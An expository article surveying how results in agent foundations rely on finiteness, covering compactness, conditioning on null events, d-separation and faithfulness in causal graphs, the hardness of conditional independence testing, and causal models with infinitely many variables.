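# How Much Agent Foundations Results Depend on Finite and Discrete Assumptions

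## What finite and discrete assumptions provide

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is to believe, decide, cause and act as an agent. Researchers look for definitions and theorems that hold whether the agent is a person, a company or a computer program. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, and compares it to Alan Turing's theory of computation. Commenters replied that only experiment can show where such mathematics applies. Either way, a field with few experiments depends heavily on the hypotheses of its theorems, and one of the most common is that something is finite.

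A finite assumption can limit the number of variables, the values each variable can take, the acts or policies open to the agent, or the number of time steps. A typical model limits all four. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, describes a world with finite sets of hidden states, observations and actions, which runs for N steps. At each step the agent receives an observation that depends on the hidden state and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state.

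Some of the four assumptions can hold while others fail. A single thermometer reading is one variable with infinitely many possible values, while a coin tossed forever gives infinitely many variables with two values each. Finitely many actions also do not guarantee finitely many policies. A policy is a rule for every situation the agent might meet, so the number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, a deterministic policy must name an action after each of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 observation sequences, so there are 2^2046 such policies. If the steps never end, there are uncountably many. If the agent can randomise, there are uncountably many even with a single step, since the probability of the first action can be any number between 0 and 1.

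### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Has n elements for some whole number n | The faces of a die |
| Countable | One can list the elements as first, second, third and so on | The integers: 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … |
| Uncountable | No such list contains every element | The real numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Discrete | Made of separated points, with no notion of one point approaching another | The integers, which are discrete but infinite |
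| Compact | Every cover by open sets has a finite subcover | The interval [0, 1], endpoints included |
| Measurable | Said of a set that has a probability | The numbers from 0.2 to 0.5, with probability 0.3 under the uniform distribution on [0, 1] |
| Null event | An event of probability zero that may still be possible | A uniform random number equals exactly 0.5 |
| Countable additivity | The probabilities of countably many exclusive events sum to the probability of their union | The first head comes on toss 1, 2, 3, …: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 |

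Finite additivity demands the summing rule only for finitely many events at a time.

Compactness is the least intuitive entry and the one most often used in place of finiteness. A set is compact if any collection of open sets that covers it includes a finite number that also cover it. An open set contains a little room around each of its points. The open intervals (1/2, 1), (1/3, 1), (1/4, 1) and so on cover the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but any finite selection of them misses numbers close to 0. Adding the endpoints 0 and 1 makes the set compact. Any open set that covers 0 also covers a small stretch beside it, so finitely many of the intervals are enough to cover the numbers between that stretch and 1.

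In *Compactness and Compactification*, Tao explains compactness through four facts about finite sets: every real-valued function is bounded, every such function reaches a maximum, every sequence has a constant subsequence, and every cover has a finite subcover. All four are false for infinite sets. They hold on [0, 1] if the functions are continuous, the covers are open, and the subsequence only has to converge to a point in the set. Even with these changes, they are false on (0, 1) and on the whole real line.

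### What comes free with a finite set

Some of the benefits of finiteness vanish as soon as a set is countably infinite, and others last until it is uncountable.

A guaranteed best act is one of the first things lost without the finiteness assumption. An agent with finitely many acts can find a best one by comparing them in turn. But if the acts pay every amount below 1, then for any act that pays x, another pays (1 + x)/2, which is more, so no act is best and the agent cannot follow the rule "choose the best act". A maximum does exist if the space of acts is compact and the payoff is continuous. Tao gives a short proof: take a sequence of acts whose payoffs approach their least upper bound, pass to a convergent subsequence, and the act it converges to attains that bound. Both conditions are needed. For example, the function that equals x below 1 and 0 at x = 1 is discontinuous and has no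 maximum on [0, 1], even though the interval is compact. Compactness plays a similar role in fixed-point theorems, which a later section covers.

The uniform distribution also fails to extend to the integers. On n elements, it gives each a probability of 1/n. Suppose every integer had the same probability p. If p is zero, countable additivity makes the total zero. If p is positive, any set of more than 1/p integers has a total probability above 1. So no countably additive uniform distribution on the integers exists. A distribution that is only finitely additive can give the even numbers probability 1/2 and every single number probability 0, but then a union of countably many null events can have probability 1. An uncountable set can still have a countably additive uniform distribution, such as length on [0, 1].

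Finite sums always have a value, and the order of the terms never matters. Infinite sums can diverge, and the value of some that converge depends on the order of their terms. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693, but the same terms can be rearranged to add up to any real number. Expected utility is a sum over outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from four axioms on preferences. Levine states it for a finite set of outcomes, so neither problem can arise.

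Finiteness also ensures that recursion ends. An agent with N steps can work out the best last action, then the best action before that, and so on back to the first. Without a last step, this calculation has no starting point. Similarly, a finite set of variables with no cyclic dependencies always includes one that depends on none of the others. If instead each day's value copies the previous day's and the days go back forever, no such variable exists, and "always 0" and "always 1" both satisfy every equation. Well-foundedness is the condition that rules out these infinite backward chains, and it matters most for causal models with infinitely many variables.

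Another benefit of finite sets also holds for countable ones. Every subset has a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of its members. This fails for length on [0, 1], because the axiom of choice implies that some subsets cannot be given a length without violating either countable additivity or the rule that shifting a set leaves its length unchanged. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1914 that, on a sphere, even a finitely additive distribution cannot assign a probability to every subset while giving congruent subsets the same probability. Theories of agents in continuous worlds therefore use only measurable events, and a proof that constructs a new event or policy has to check that the result is still measurable.

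A countable set of outcomes also allows every outcome to have positive probability, for example by assigning them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. This is impossible for an uncountable set, because at most n outcomes can have probability 1/n or more for each positive integer n. The outcomes with positive probability therefore form a countable list, and all the others have probability zero.

### Conditioning on a null event

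This last loss is the most serious because the usual definition of conditional probability, P(B given A) = P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0 when A has probability 0.

The standard illustration is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes an object somewhere on the globe, where the probability that it lies in a region is proportional to the region's area. A measurement then shows that the object lies on a particular great circle through the poles. The problem is to find the probability that it is within 30° of the equator.

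The circle has probability zero, so one conditions on a thin strip around it instead and lets the strip shrink. One choice is the strip of all points within a small distance of the circle. Its width is the same everywhere, so the probability spreads evenly along it, and the probability of a latitude between −30° and 30° is 60°/180° = 1/3. Another choice is the strip of all points whose longitude is within a small angle of the circle's. This strip is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Its width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, and half the area under cos φ from −90° to 90° lies between −30° and 30°, so the probability is 1/2. The answers differ even though both strips shrink to the same circle and both calculations start from the same distribution.

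*The lion in the attic* (Bungert and Wacker, 2020) gives an example that doesn't involve spheres. Take two independent standard normal variables X and Y and condition on X + Y = 0, which is the same event as Y/X = −1 except at the point X = 0. Conditioning through the sum gives X a density proportional to exp(−x²), which peaks at zero. Conditioning through the ratio gives the density |x| exp(−x²), which vanishes at zero. The densities differ, again, because of the shape of the strip around the line. The sum gives a band of constant width, while the ratio gives a wedge that narrows to zero width at the origin.

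According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov explained that latitude on a great circle has a distribution only when we regard the circle as a member of a partition of the sphere into circles through the same poles. Borel also wanted an account of how somebody carries out the measurement. Later proposals differ mainly in what else they require. Bungert and Wacker use ordinary Euclidean distance, which is equivalent to always choosing the strip of constant width. Trésor and Lukashchuk let the modeller specify a distance along with the prior distribution, and prove that the two together determine a unique answer. The standard theorem of measure theory applies on a standard Borel space (a separable, completely metrizable space with only its measurable sets kept). It gives conditional distributions for all values of a variable at once, but only up to a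 null set of values, so it doesn't determine the distribution at any single value with probability zero.

The extra choice has measurable consequences. Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated an instrument that reports one angle of a rotating body, and had two analysts infer a second angle using different notions of distance. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, only the analyst whose distance matched the instrument's produced 90% intervals that contained the true angle at the stated rate. The two analysts' results agreed when the noise was small and differed more as it grew. In ordinary use the problem can go unnoticed because, as Bungert and Wacker note, conditioning on the reading of a specified variable already fixes the strip.

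A finite grid avoids the division by zero, but the answer still depends on how the grid is drawn. If we cut the globe into cells along lines of latitude and longitude, the great circle becomes a column of cells that get smaller toward the poles. Every cell has positive probability, so the ratio formula works, and the answer is close to 1/2 at any fine resolution. If we turn the grid so that the same circle runs along its equator, the answer is close to 1/3. In both cases the shape of the cells determines the answer, so the finite model gives a definite number without anyone having to justify choosing it over the other.

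### Structure that nobody argued for

In *The Promise and Peril of Finite Sets*, David "davidad" Dalrymple argues that the seemingly harmless assumption that X is a finite set brings in a lot of extra structure. It provides a code that represents each element exactly in a limited number of bits, a distance that is the same between any two different elements, and a compact topology. It also provides a group of symmetries that can rearrange the elements in any way, a uniform distribution that those symmetries seem to justify, an order for breaking ties, and the ability to split the set into single points and treat each separately. All of this depends on the assumption that there is a definite answer to whether any two elements are the same.

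In Dalrymple's examples, the answer to what counts as one item is missing or open to manipulation. Biologists who measure diversity by counting species have to decide whether two specimens belong to the same species. Someone who gives every moral theory an equal vote favours theories with many variants. A computer network that gives every participant an equal vote is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as thousands. The resulting errors can grow without limit, and an adversary can deliberately increase them.

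The remedy has three steps. The first is to name the kind of thing in question and refer to it as a space, such as the space of species, instead of a set. The second is to model it with a more general kind of space, such as a metric, topological or measurable space. This usually means less structure, because finite sets have so much. The third is to add the structure the problem needs and give a reason for it. For biodiversity, that might be genetic similarity. For the network, it might be a measure of computing power or money staked, which an attacker cannot increase by inventing names. Sometimes a theorem determines this structure. For example, a compact topological group, such as the rotations of a circle, has exactly one probability distribution that the group operation leaves unchanged.

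How much this helps varies from case to case. Dalrymple concedes that finding a suitable measure over moral theories is as open a problem as counting them was, though perhaps a more promising one to work on. A commenter pointed out a second problem with another of the examples, adding up the utility of all individuals. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so sums across individuals have no clear meaning even when the individuals are easy to count. Dalrymple still considers finite sets a good place to start, and often sufficient.

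Computers can work with real numbers even though they cannot store one in full. In the theory of computation on infinite objects, a program reads only as many digits of its input as it needs for an output of the desired accuracy. Dalrymple uses this theory to answer readers who will resist the move because of the storage limit, a worry Dalrymple once shared. In the same theory, if a program can confirm a property at each point where it holds, then on a compact space a program can also confirm that the property holds everywhere. Martín Escardó has written a program that takes any test on infinite strings of bits and finds a string that passes, if there is one. It works because a test that always halts reads only finitely many bits.

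### The objection that real machines are finite

One argument for finite assumptions is that any computer that runs an agent has finite memory and handles numbers with finite precision. On this view, theorems about finite sets are literally true of real agents, and the continuum is a convenience that causes its own paradoxes.

Statistical learning theory offers the best support for this view. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer, 2024) studies learners whose inputs and outputs lie on the finite grid of numbers a machine can represent. For inputs with d coordinates, where d is more than two, the classical bound on the gap between performance on N samples and performance in general shrinks like 1/N^(1/d), which is very slow when d is large. Because the grid is finite, the rate improves to 1/√N whatever d is.

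Kratsios and colleagues point out that under classical methods the constant in the bound can grow with the number of dimensions and the precision of the machine, so that the better rate makes no visible difference at realistic sample sizes. One of their bounds, on the distance between the true distribution and the sampled one, has order k/√N, where k is the number of possible data points. Ten inputs with a thousand levels each give k = 10^30, and the bound is of little use until N approaches 10^60. Finiteness alone does not give usable numbers here, so they bring geometry back in by representing the finite set in a space of adjustable dimension, accepting a slower rate in return for a smaller constant.

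Any finite theorem whose bound depends on the size of the set can remain true but become uninformative as the set grows. Suppose a result assumes that every outcome has probability at least ε, and its error bound contains 1/ε. With n outcomes, ε cannot exceed 1/n. A single 32-bit sensor has about 4.3 billion possible readings, so 1/ε is at least that large, and each added bit doubles this minimum.

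A finite theorem can also depend on how someone divides the outcomes. In *No Place to Stand*, Norton (2021) imagines police who know only that an art thief is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. If they count possibilities equally, each city gets a probability of 1/3, and the same holds if they list ten hiding places in each. If a confederate of the thief then divides Boston into 1,000 hiding places and leaves the other cities at ten, the probability of Boston rises to 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. Dividing New York instead would make New York the most probable city, and the list of outcomes is finite in every case. Norton further argues that if a rule computes support only from the logical relations among finitely many propositions, its results must either keep changing under such divisions or end up the same everywhere. One can stop dividing at some preferred point, but the reason for stopping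 has to come from outside the rule.

A probability distribution chosen in advance is one such outside ingredient. If we assign Boston probability 1/3 before listing its thousand hiding places, those places divide the 1/3 among them and Boston's total doesn't change. A finite theorem that holds for any distribution, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, can therefore still hold when outcomes are divided more finely. A theorem that counts outcomes or assumes they are equally likely may not.

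Bounds also matter in logic. Levine describes two programs that read each other's source code, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate. A bounded form of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that both cooperate if k is large enough. How large k must be for a specific proof system is an open problem. Levine notes that an explicit polynomial bound would give a sufficient proof length, whereas the current argument shows only that one exists.

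## Causal graphs whose variables take continuous values

A causal graph has one node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly influence the second. The arrows never form a cycle. Textbook examples usually give each variable a few possible values, but temperatures, distances and many other quantities vary continuously. The main theorem about causal graphs also holds for continuous values if the number of variables is finite. But learning a graph from data becomes much harder.

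### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning X gives no information about Y to someone who already knows Z. For finite variables, this means that P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) whenever z has positive probability. A continuous Z takes each value with probability zero, so the general definition instead requires that, for all measurable sets A and B, P(X in A and Y in B | Z) = P(X in A | Z) P(Y in B | Z) for all values of Z outside a set of probability zero. Changing the conditional distributions on a set of Z values with probability zero does not affect whether this condition holds, so the definition avoids the problem of conditioning on a single event of probability zero.

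The Markov condition connects the graph to the probabilities. As Mayer states it in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A variable's parents are those with an arrow into it, and its descendants are those one can reach from it by following arrows. Three small graphs show the consequences:

| Graph | Arrows | Does the graph guarantee that X and Y are independent? | Does it guarantee this given Z? |
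|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Z → Y | No | Yes |
| Fork | X ← Z → Y | No | Yes |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | Yes | No |

Conditioning on a collider can make independent variables correlated. Suppose X and Y are independent standard normal variables and Z is their sum plus standard normal noise. The correlation between X and Y is 0 overall but −1/2 among cases with the same Z, because a higher X then leaves less of Z to come from Y.

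d-separation extends the table to larger graphs. Take any path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of variables blocks the path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on the path. It also blocks the path if there is a collider whose middle node is outside the set and has no descendants in it. The set d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that d-separation implies conditional independence under the Markov condition. Later authors extended the result to variables with a joint density, and Forré and Mooij extended it in 2017 to all standard Borel spaces.

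### Why d-separation still implies independence

Fritz and Klingler (2023), in *The d-Separation Criterion in Categorical Probability*, prove the result for finite, Gaussian and standard Borel variables at once. They work in a Markov category, an abstract setting with just enough structure to reason about random processes. Its objects are spaces of values, and its morphisms are processes that turn an input into a random output. In the finite case, a process is a table with one probability distribution over outputs for each input. One can run processes in sequence or side by side, and copy or discard values. Running a process and discarding all its output is the same as discarding its input.

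In this setting, a causal graph becomes a wiring diagram. Each variable has a box that generates it, and wires carry its value to the boxes that use it. Z d-separates X from Y if X and Y are disconnected after we discard all the other variables, remove any box whose output is now unused, and cut the Z wires. In a chain or a fork, cutting Z disconnects X from Y. In a collider, the box for Z has both X and Y as inputs, so it still connects them after the cut. If we discard Z instead, its box is removed and X and Y are disconnected. Fritz and Klingler prove that, for every causal graph, this test agrees with the definition of d-separation in terms of paths.

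Their theorem also requires conditionals to exist. Whenever a process generates X and Y together from an input, it must be possible to generate X from that input first, and then Y from X and the same input. For finite variables, this is the formula P(x, y | a) = P(x | a) P(y | x, a). Dividing P(x, y | a) by P(x | a) gives the last factor, which can be any distribution over Y where P(x | a) = 0.

The proof adds the boxes one at a time, each after the boxes that supply its inputs. Suppose first that every variable belongs to one of three groups, X, Y and Z. At each stage, the proof writes the joint distribution so far as a two-step process that generates the Y and Z variables together, then generates the X variables from the Z variables alone. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in any distribution of this form. Because Z d-separates X from Y, no box involves both an X variable and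 a Y variable. A box that involves only Y and Z variables can join the first step. A box that involves only X and Z variables may generate a new Z variable from an X variable, but the form requires the Z variables to come first. The existence of conditionals lets the proof reverse the order, generating the new Z variable from the earlier Z variables and then the X variables from all of the Z variables. If the graph has further variables, the proof discards those it can and assigns the rest to X's group or Y's group according to which piece of the cut diagram they lie in.

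The chain X → Z → Y needs only one reversal. The graph generates X and then Z from X, but by Bayes' rule we can generate Z first and then X from Z. The box for Y uses only Z, so X and Y are now each generated from Z alone.

The argument never counts the values of a variable. It does use the finite number of variables, since it adds boxes until none remain.

The conditional distributions used in this proof exist on standard Borel spaces such as the real line. For any one set A, the probability that X is in A given Z = z is well defined outside a null set of values z. But there are uncountably many sets A, and a union of uncountably many null sets need not be null. On the real line, the probabilities of countably many intervals, those from −∞ up to each rational number, determine the whole distribution. By countable additivity, a union of countably many null sets is null, so these probabilities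 define a conditional distribution of X for almost every z. On arbitrary measurable spaces, conditional distributions can fail to exist, and the proof then fails at the reversal step.

Predicting the effects of interventions requires more than a joint distribution. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) therefore treats a causal model as a graph with one process per variable. When X is continuous, setting it to exactly 0.5 gives the next process an input of probability zero, and the joint distribution does not determine the process's output for that input. In a finite model where every combination of values has positive probability, the joint distribution determines every process.

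### Copies of one coin

Some rules for combining independences, the best known being the intersection axiom, need an extra hypothesis that is easy to confuse with finiteness. Under this axiom, if X is independent of Y given Z, and X is independent of Z given Y, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z).

If X, Y and Z all equal the result of one fair coin toss, then X is constant given Z, and so independent of Y. Likewise, X is independent of Z given Y. But the pair (Y, Z) determines X, so the axiom fails for three variables with two values each.

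The example lacks positivity, the assumption that every combination of values has positive probability. Under positivity the axiom has a short proof. The two hypotheses give P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) and P(x | y, z) = P(x | y), so P(x | z) = P(x | y) for every y and z. The left side does not depend on y and the right side does not depend on z, so both are constant and X is independent of the pair. In the coin example, only the pairs (heads, heads) and (tails, tails) occur, so the equation does not relate the probabilities given heads to those given tails. The proof also works under the weaker condition that one can get from any possible pair (y, z) to any other by changing one coordinate at a time and passing only through possible pairs.

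For continuous variables, positivity means that the joint density is positive everywhere, since each single combination of values has probability zero. The intersection axiom holds under this condition, but it fails for three copies of a uniform random number, as it did for the coin. So finiteness is neither sufficient nor necessary for the axiom. d-separation implies independence without finiteness or positivity. Positivity matters for finding the smallest set of variables such that conditioning on it makes X independent of all the others. The intersection axiom makes this set unique, whereas in the coin example Y alone and Z alone both qualify.

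### Faithfulness

The converse of the theorem can fail, because variables can be conditionally independent without being d-separated. A distribution is faithful to a graph if it has only the conditional independences that d-separation implies. Boeken, Forré and Mooij give three ways faithfulness can fail: a variable is constant and so transmits no information, a variable exactly copies another, or the effects of two paths cancel. For example, opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating by just enough to offset it. The room temperature is then independent of whether the window is open, even though the window affects it along both paths.

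Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, and they often defend the assumption on the grounds that exceptions have measure zero. Spirtes and colleagues proved this in 1993 for linear Gaussian models, and Meek in 1995 for discrete ones. In the window example, let a be the direct effect of A on C, b the effect of A on B, and c the effect of B on C. The effects cancel only if a + bc = 0, and the solutions form a surface with zero volume in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. In both families, every independence beyond those the graph implies corresponds to polynomial equations in the parameters, and the solutions have zero volume unless the equations hold for all parameter values. A finite graph has finitely many such independences, so the exceptions together still have zero volume.

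The argument assumes that the parameters come from a distribution with a density. That assumption is doubtful for a thermostat, which engineers design to cancel disturbances. Near-cancellation is also common. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the total effect a + bc lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 10% of the time, and an effect that small may be indistinguishable from zero in a small sample.

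When finitely many parameters can't describe the distributions, there is no standard volume with which to define "measure zero", so Boeken, Forré and Mooij use a topological notion. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that, among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. Open means that a sufficiently small change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and dense means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful one faithful. The result covers all standard Borel variables with at least two values. It also shows that a faithful distribution always exists, so no criterion based on the graph alone could find more independences than d-separation does.

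Lauritzen (2024) proves that if distributions satisfying a conditional independence converge in total variation, their limit satisfies it too. The distributions that satisfy any given additional independence therefore form a closed set. There are finitely many of these sets, so their union is closed, and the set of distributions with no additional independence is open.

"Open and dense" is a weak form of "almost all", because an open and dense set can have small measure. For example, if we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and surround them with open intervals of length 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, the union is open and dense, but its total length is at most 0.01. Boeken, Forré and Mooij also recover the measure-zero result for conditional exponential families, a broad class of parametric models, when the model satisfies some regularity conditions and has at least one faithful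 parameter value.

### Testing for conditional independence

Inferring a graph requires deciding from a sample which conditional independences hold. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions if the conditioning variable is continuous.

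For a fixed sample size and a level α, such as 5%, a test of conditional independence has valid level if it wrongly rejects at most α of the time for every conditionally independent distribution with a joint density. Its power against a conditionally dependent distribution is the probability that it correctly rejects. Shah and Peters proved that a test with valid level has power at most α against every conditionally dependent distribution with a density. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α does as well. The theorem still holds when all the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

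The proof encodes X in the digits of Z. It starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, keeps the first twenty decimals of Z, and appends the leading digits of X. The new Z differs from the old one by less than 10^−20, but it determines X up to rounding, so Y gives no further information about X. Adding noise small enough to leave the digits readable gives the new distribution a density. If a test rejects the dependent distribution with probability greater than α, it will normally do the same for this conditionally independent one, so its level is not valid. A test could be designed to detect one particular encoding, so the full proof considers many encodings and shows that the test fails to detect at least one of them.

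Tests of conditional independence can fail even when the distributions they must separate are far apart, because the events that distinguish those distributions can be too fine for any given test. Shah and Peters give a dependent distribution whose total variation distance from every conditionally independent one is at least 1/24, so the failure can't be explained by conditionally independent distributions being dense in total variation.

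Of the three variables, only Z must be continuous for the theorem to hold; X and Y can be discrete. If Z has two values, one can test whether X and Y are independent at each value of Z and combine the results. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland 2026) proves that this works for any Z with countably many possible values. The test has valid level at every sample size, and with probability one its result converges to the truth as the sample grows.

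The impossibility theorem matters in practice even though recorded data always have finitely many values, because testing whether X and Y are independent within groups requires several observations with the same Z. If Z is a 32-bit reading spread evenly over its possible values, a million observations contain only about 116 matching pairs. Rounding Z more coarsely gives larger groups but tests a different hypothesis. If X and Y both follow Z closely, they are dependent within a wide bin even when they are independent given the exact value of Z.

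### Weaker guarantees

Many practical tests have only pointwise level. For each conditionally independent distribution, the rate of false rejections eventually drops to α or below, but the sample size needed can depend on the distribution. This weaker guarantee is enough for some problems. For example, the t-test for a zero mean has pointwise level and eventually detects any nonzero mean when the variance is finite, although Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test with uniform level can do so. Györfi and Walk claimed a similar result for conditional independence in 2012, but Neykov and colleagues later found an error in the proof.

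Sutherland settles the question by proving that, for any test with pointwise level α and any ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution against which the test's power is at most α + ε in the limit of large samples. The proof divides the range of Z into narrow, numbered stripes. X and Y are drawn independently from the lower half of their range in odd stripes and from the upper half in even stripes, so they are independent given Z. In a second distribution, a coin toss unrelated to Z picks the half for both variables, so they are dependent given Z. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2 however narrow the stripes are, but a fixed test on a fixed number of observations cannot distinguish them once the stripes are narrow enough. Sutherland then combines stripes of ever smaller width, in ever less probable regions of Z, into one conditionally independent distribution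 that produces misleading test results at infinitely many sample sizes.

This result is less restrictive than Shah and Peters's theorem. Sutherland also constructs a test with pointwise level whose limiting power exceeds α against every dependent distribution. That power reaches 1 when a numerical measure of the dependence is above a chosen threshold. No such test can have a threshold of zero.

Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, reach a related conclusion for measurements that are never exact. They consider tests that return a verdict only when a sufficiently precise measurement would settle the question, and otherwise return no verdict. Closeness between distributions then means weak convergence, under which moving every data point by a tiny amount changes the distribution only slightly. One can approximate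 any distribution by one on finitely many points, then shift those points slightly so that no two share a value of Z. Z then determines both X and Y, so X and Y are independent given Z. Conditionally independent distributions therefore lie arbitrarily close to every distribution, as do dependent ones. So if Z's space is complete and separable and has no isolated points, no finite-precision test is correct in the limit for all distributions.

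### Assumptions that make testing possible

All of these proofs rely on Z affecting X or Y through arbitrarily fine detail, and most remedies limit that detail. A smoothness assumption has to set a common limit on how fast the conditional distributions can change with Z. Smoothness alone is not enough, because Sutherland's result still holds even when the test needs correct level only for distributions with continuous densities whose conditional distributions vary continuously with Z, and every dependent alternative has a smooth density.

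Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues show that restricting how either X or Y depends on Z is enough to make their conditional independence given Z testable. The distribution of either X or Y given Z = z must be equicontinuous, meaning that a single bound on how fast it changes near each z applies to every distribution under consideration. If Z's space is also locally compact, as the real line is, a finite-precision test can control false rejections uniformly and detect every dependent distribution in the limit. One can also test the equicontinuity assumption from finite-precision data, but the problem of testing independence remains for distributions that violate it.

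Shah and Peters propose a more practical test for the case where X and Y are single numbers. It uses regression to predict X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and rejects conditional independence if the average product is too far from zero. Under some moment conditions, the test has the correct level in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the conditional means shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. For a one-dimensional Z, regression achieves this if the conditional means are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in Z changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For a Z with d coordinates and no special structure, at least one of the means needs smoothness of order d/2, or roughly five derivatives when d is 10. The test also misses any dependence that does not appear in the covariance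 of the prediction errors. For example, if X is standard normal and independent of Z, and Y = X², the average product tends to zero even though X determines Y.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) attributes the problems with a common kernel-based test to the same regression step. The test avoids the impossibility result when it is given the true conditional means, so its problems come from having to estimate them.

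Conditional independence tests can also rely on assumptions other than smoothness. If the distribution of X given Z is known, as in an experiment where the researcher randomises X, one can draw new values of X from it and compare them with the real ones. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes a monotone relationship. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists parametric models among the alternatives, though the tests it develops group nearby values of Z and assume smoothness.

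Boeken, Forré and Mooij connect these conditions to faithfulness. A consistent test exists for their parametric families, and for models whose conditional densities have common bounds on their size and rate of change. Standard discovery algorithms such as PC and FCI then recover the graph for an open and dense set of models as the sample size goes to infinity, except that they can't distinguish graphs with the same d-separations, such as the chain and the fork. This result doesn't give a sample size that is enough for every model in the set, because a faithful model can be arbitrarily close to one whose effects cancel.

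## Causal models with infinitely many variables or continuous time

The theorem that d-separation implies independence allows continuous values but assumes finitely many variables. A process that runs forever or changes at every instant has infinitely many. In these cases, the equations of a causal model may not determine the values of its variables, even when no variable depends on itself.

### Chains that never start

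A structural causal model has exogenous and endogenous variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and the model's randomness comes from a probability distribution over them. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as rent control replaces whatever normally determines a rent with a number.

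A finite acyclic model has exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables. The endogenous variables have an order in which each depends only on exogenous variables and earlier endogenous ones, so solving the equations in that order determines each value uniquely. An intervention only removes dependencies, so the same order still works.

*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) shows how this argument fails. In its example, X1 = X2, X2 = X3, X3 = X4 and so on, where each variable is 0 or 1. This has the same structure as an endless past in which each day's value copies the previous day's. There is no cycle, but no list of the required kind exists, and "all 0" and "all 1" are both solutions. Setting X5 to 1 makes X1 to X4 equal 1, but the variables from X6 onward can still be all 0 or all 1.

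Other chains have no solution. If the values are natural numbers and the equations are X1 = X2 + 1, X2 = X3 + 1 and so on, the values would have to decrease forever, which is impossible. An acyclic model always has a solution if each variable has finitely many possible values and finitely many parents. Any finite set of the equations then has a common solution, so by compactness the whole set does too. The solution may not be unique, as the chain of equal variables shows.

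Well-foundedness restores uniqueness by forbidding infinite backward chains of dependence. Suppose two solutions with the same exogenous values differ at some variable. They must also differ at one of its parents, then at one of that parent's parents, and so on without end, which well-foundedness rules out. A solution also exists, because one can compute each variable once its parents have values. A discrete-time process meets the condition if it has a first step, since every chain of causes leads back to that step, but not if its steps go back forever.

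### What experiments leave open

Much of the theory of finite causal models carries over to well-founded models with infinitely many discrete variables. One example is the theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened under a different action with the same exogenous values.

Suppose that in one population, half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug, and the other half never recover. In a second population, 40% always recover, 40% never do, 10% recover only with the drug and 10% only without it. In both populations the recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 50% without it, so no experiment can tell them apart. But no patients in the first population recover because of the drug, while 10% of those in the second do.

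Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that this situation is typical. They consider the results of all possible experiments on a model, including passive observation, and show that the collections of results that settle every counterfactual question form a meager set. A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every nonempty open set contains a nonempty open set that is disjoint from it. Two distributions count as close if they give similar probabilities to events that involve finitely many variables.

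The theorem requires countably many variables with countable ranges, a well-founded dependency relation, and finitely many parents for each variable. Each experiment sets finitely many variables. If there are infinitely many variables, the theorem also requires every complete assignment of values to have probability zero, as each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses does.

The proof uses a variable X with no parents and another variable Y. If certain strict inequalities hold between the experimental probabilities, one can move probability between the kinds of response, as in the drug example, without changing any experimental result. The inequalities always hold with "at most" in place of "less than", so the exceptions for each X satisfy an equation and form a nowhere dense set. Every well-founded model has a variable with no parents, and there are only countably many candidates for X, so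 the union of all the exceptions is meager. This last step would fail with uncountably many variables.

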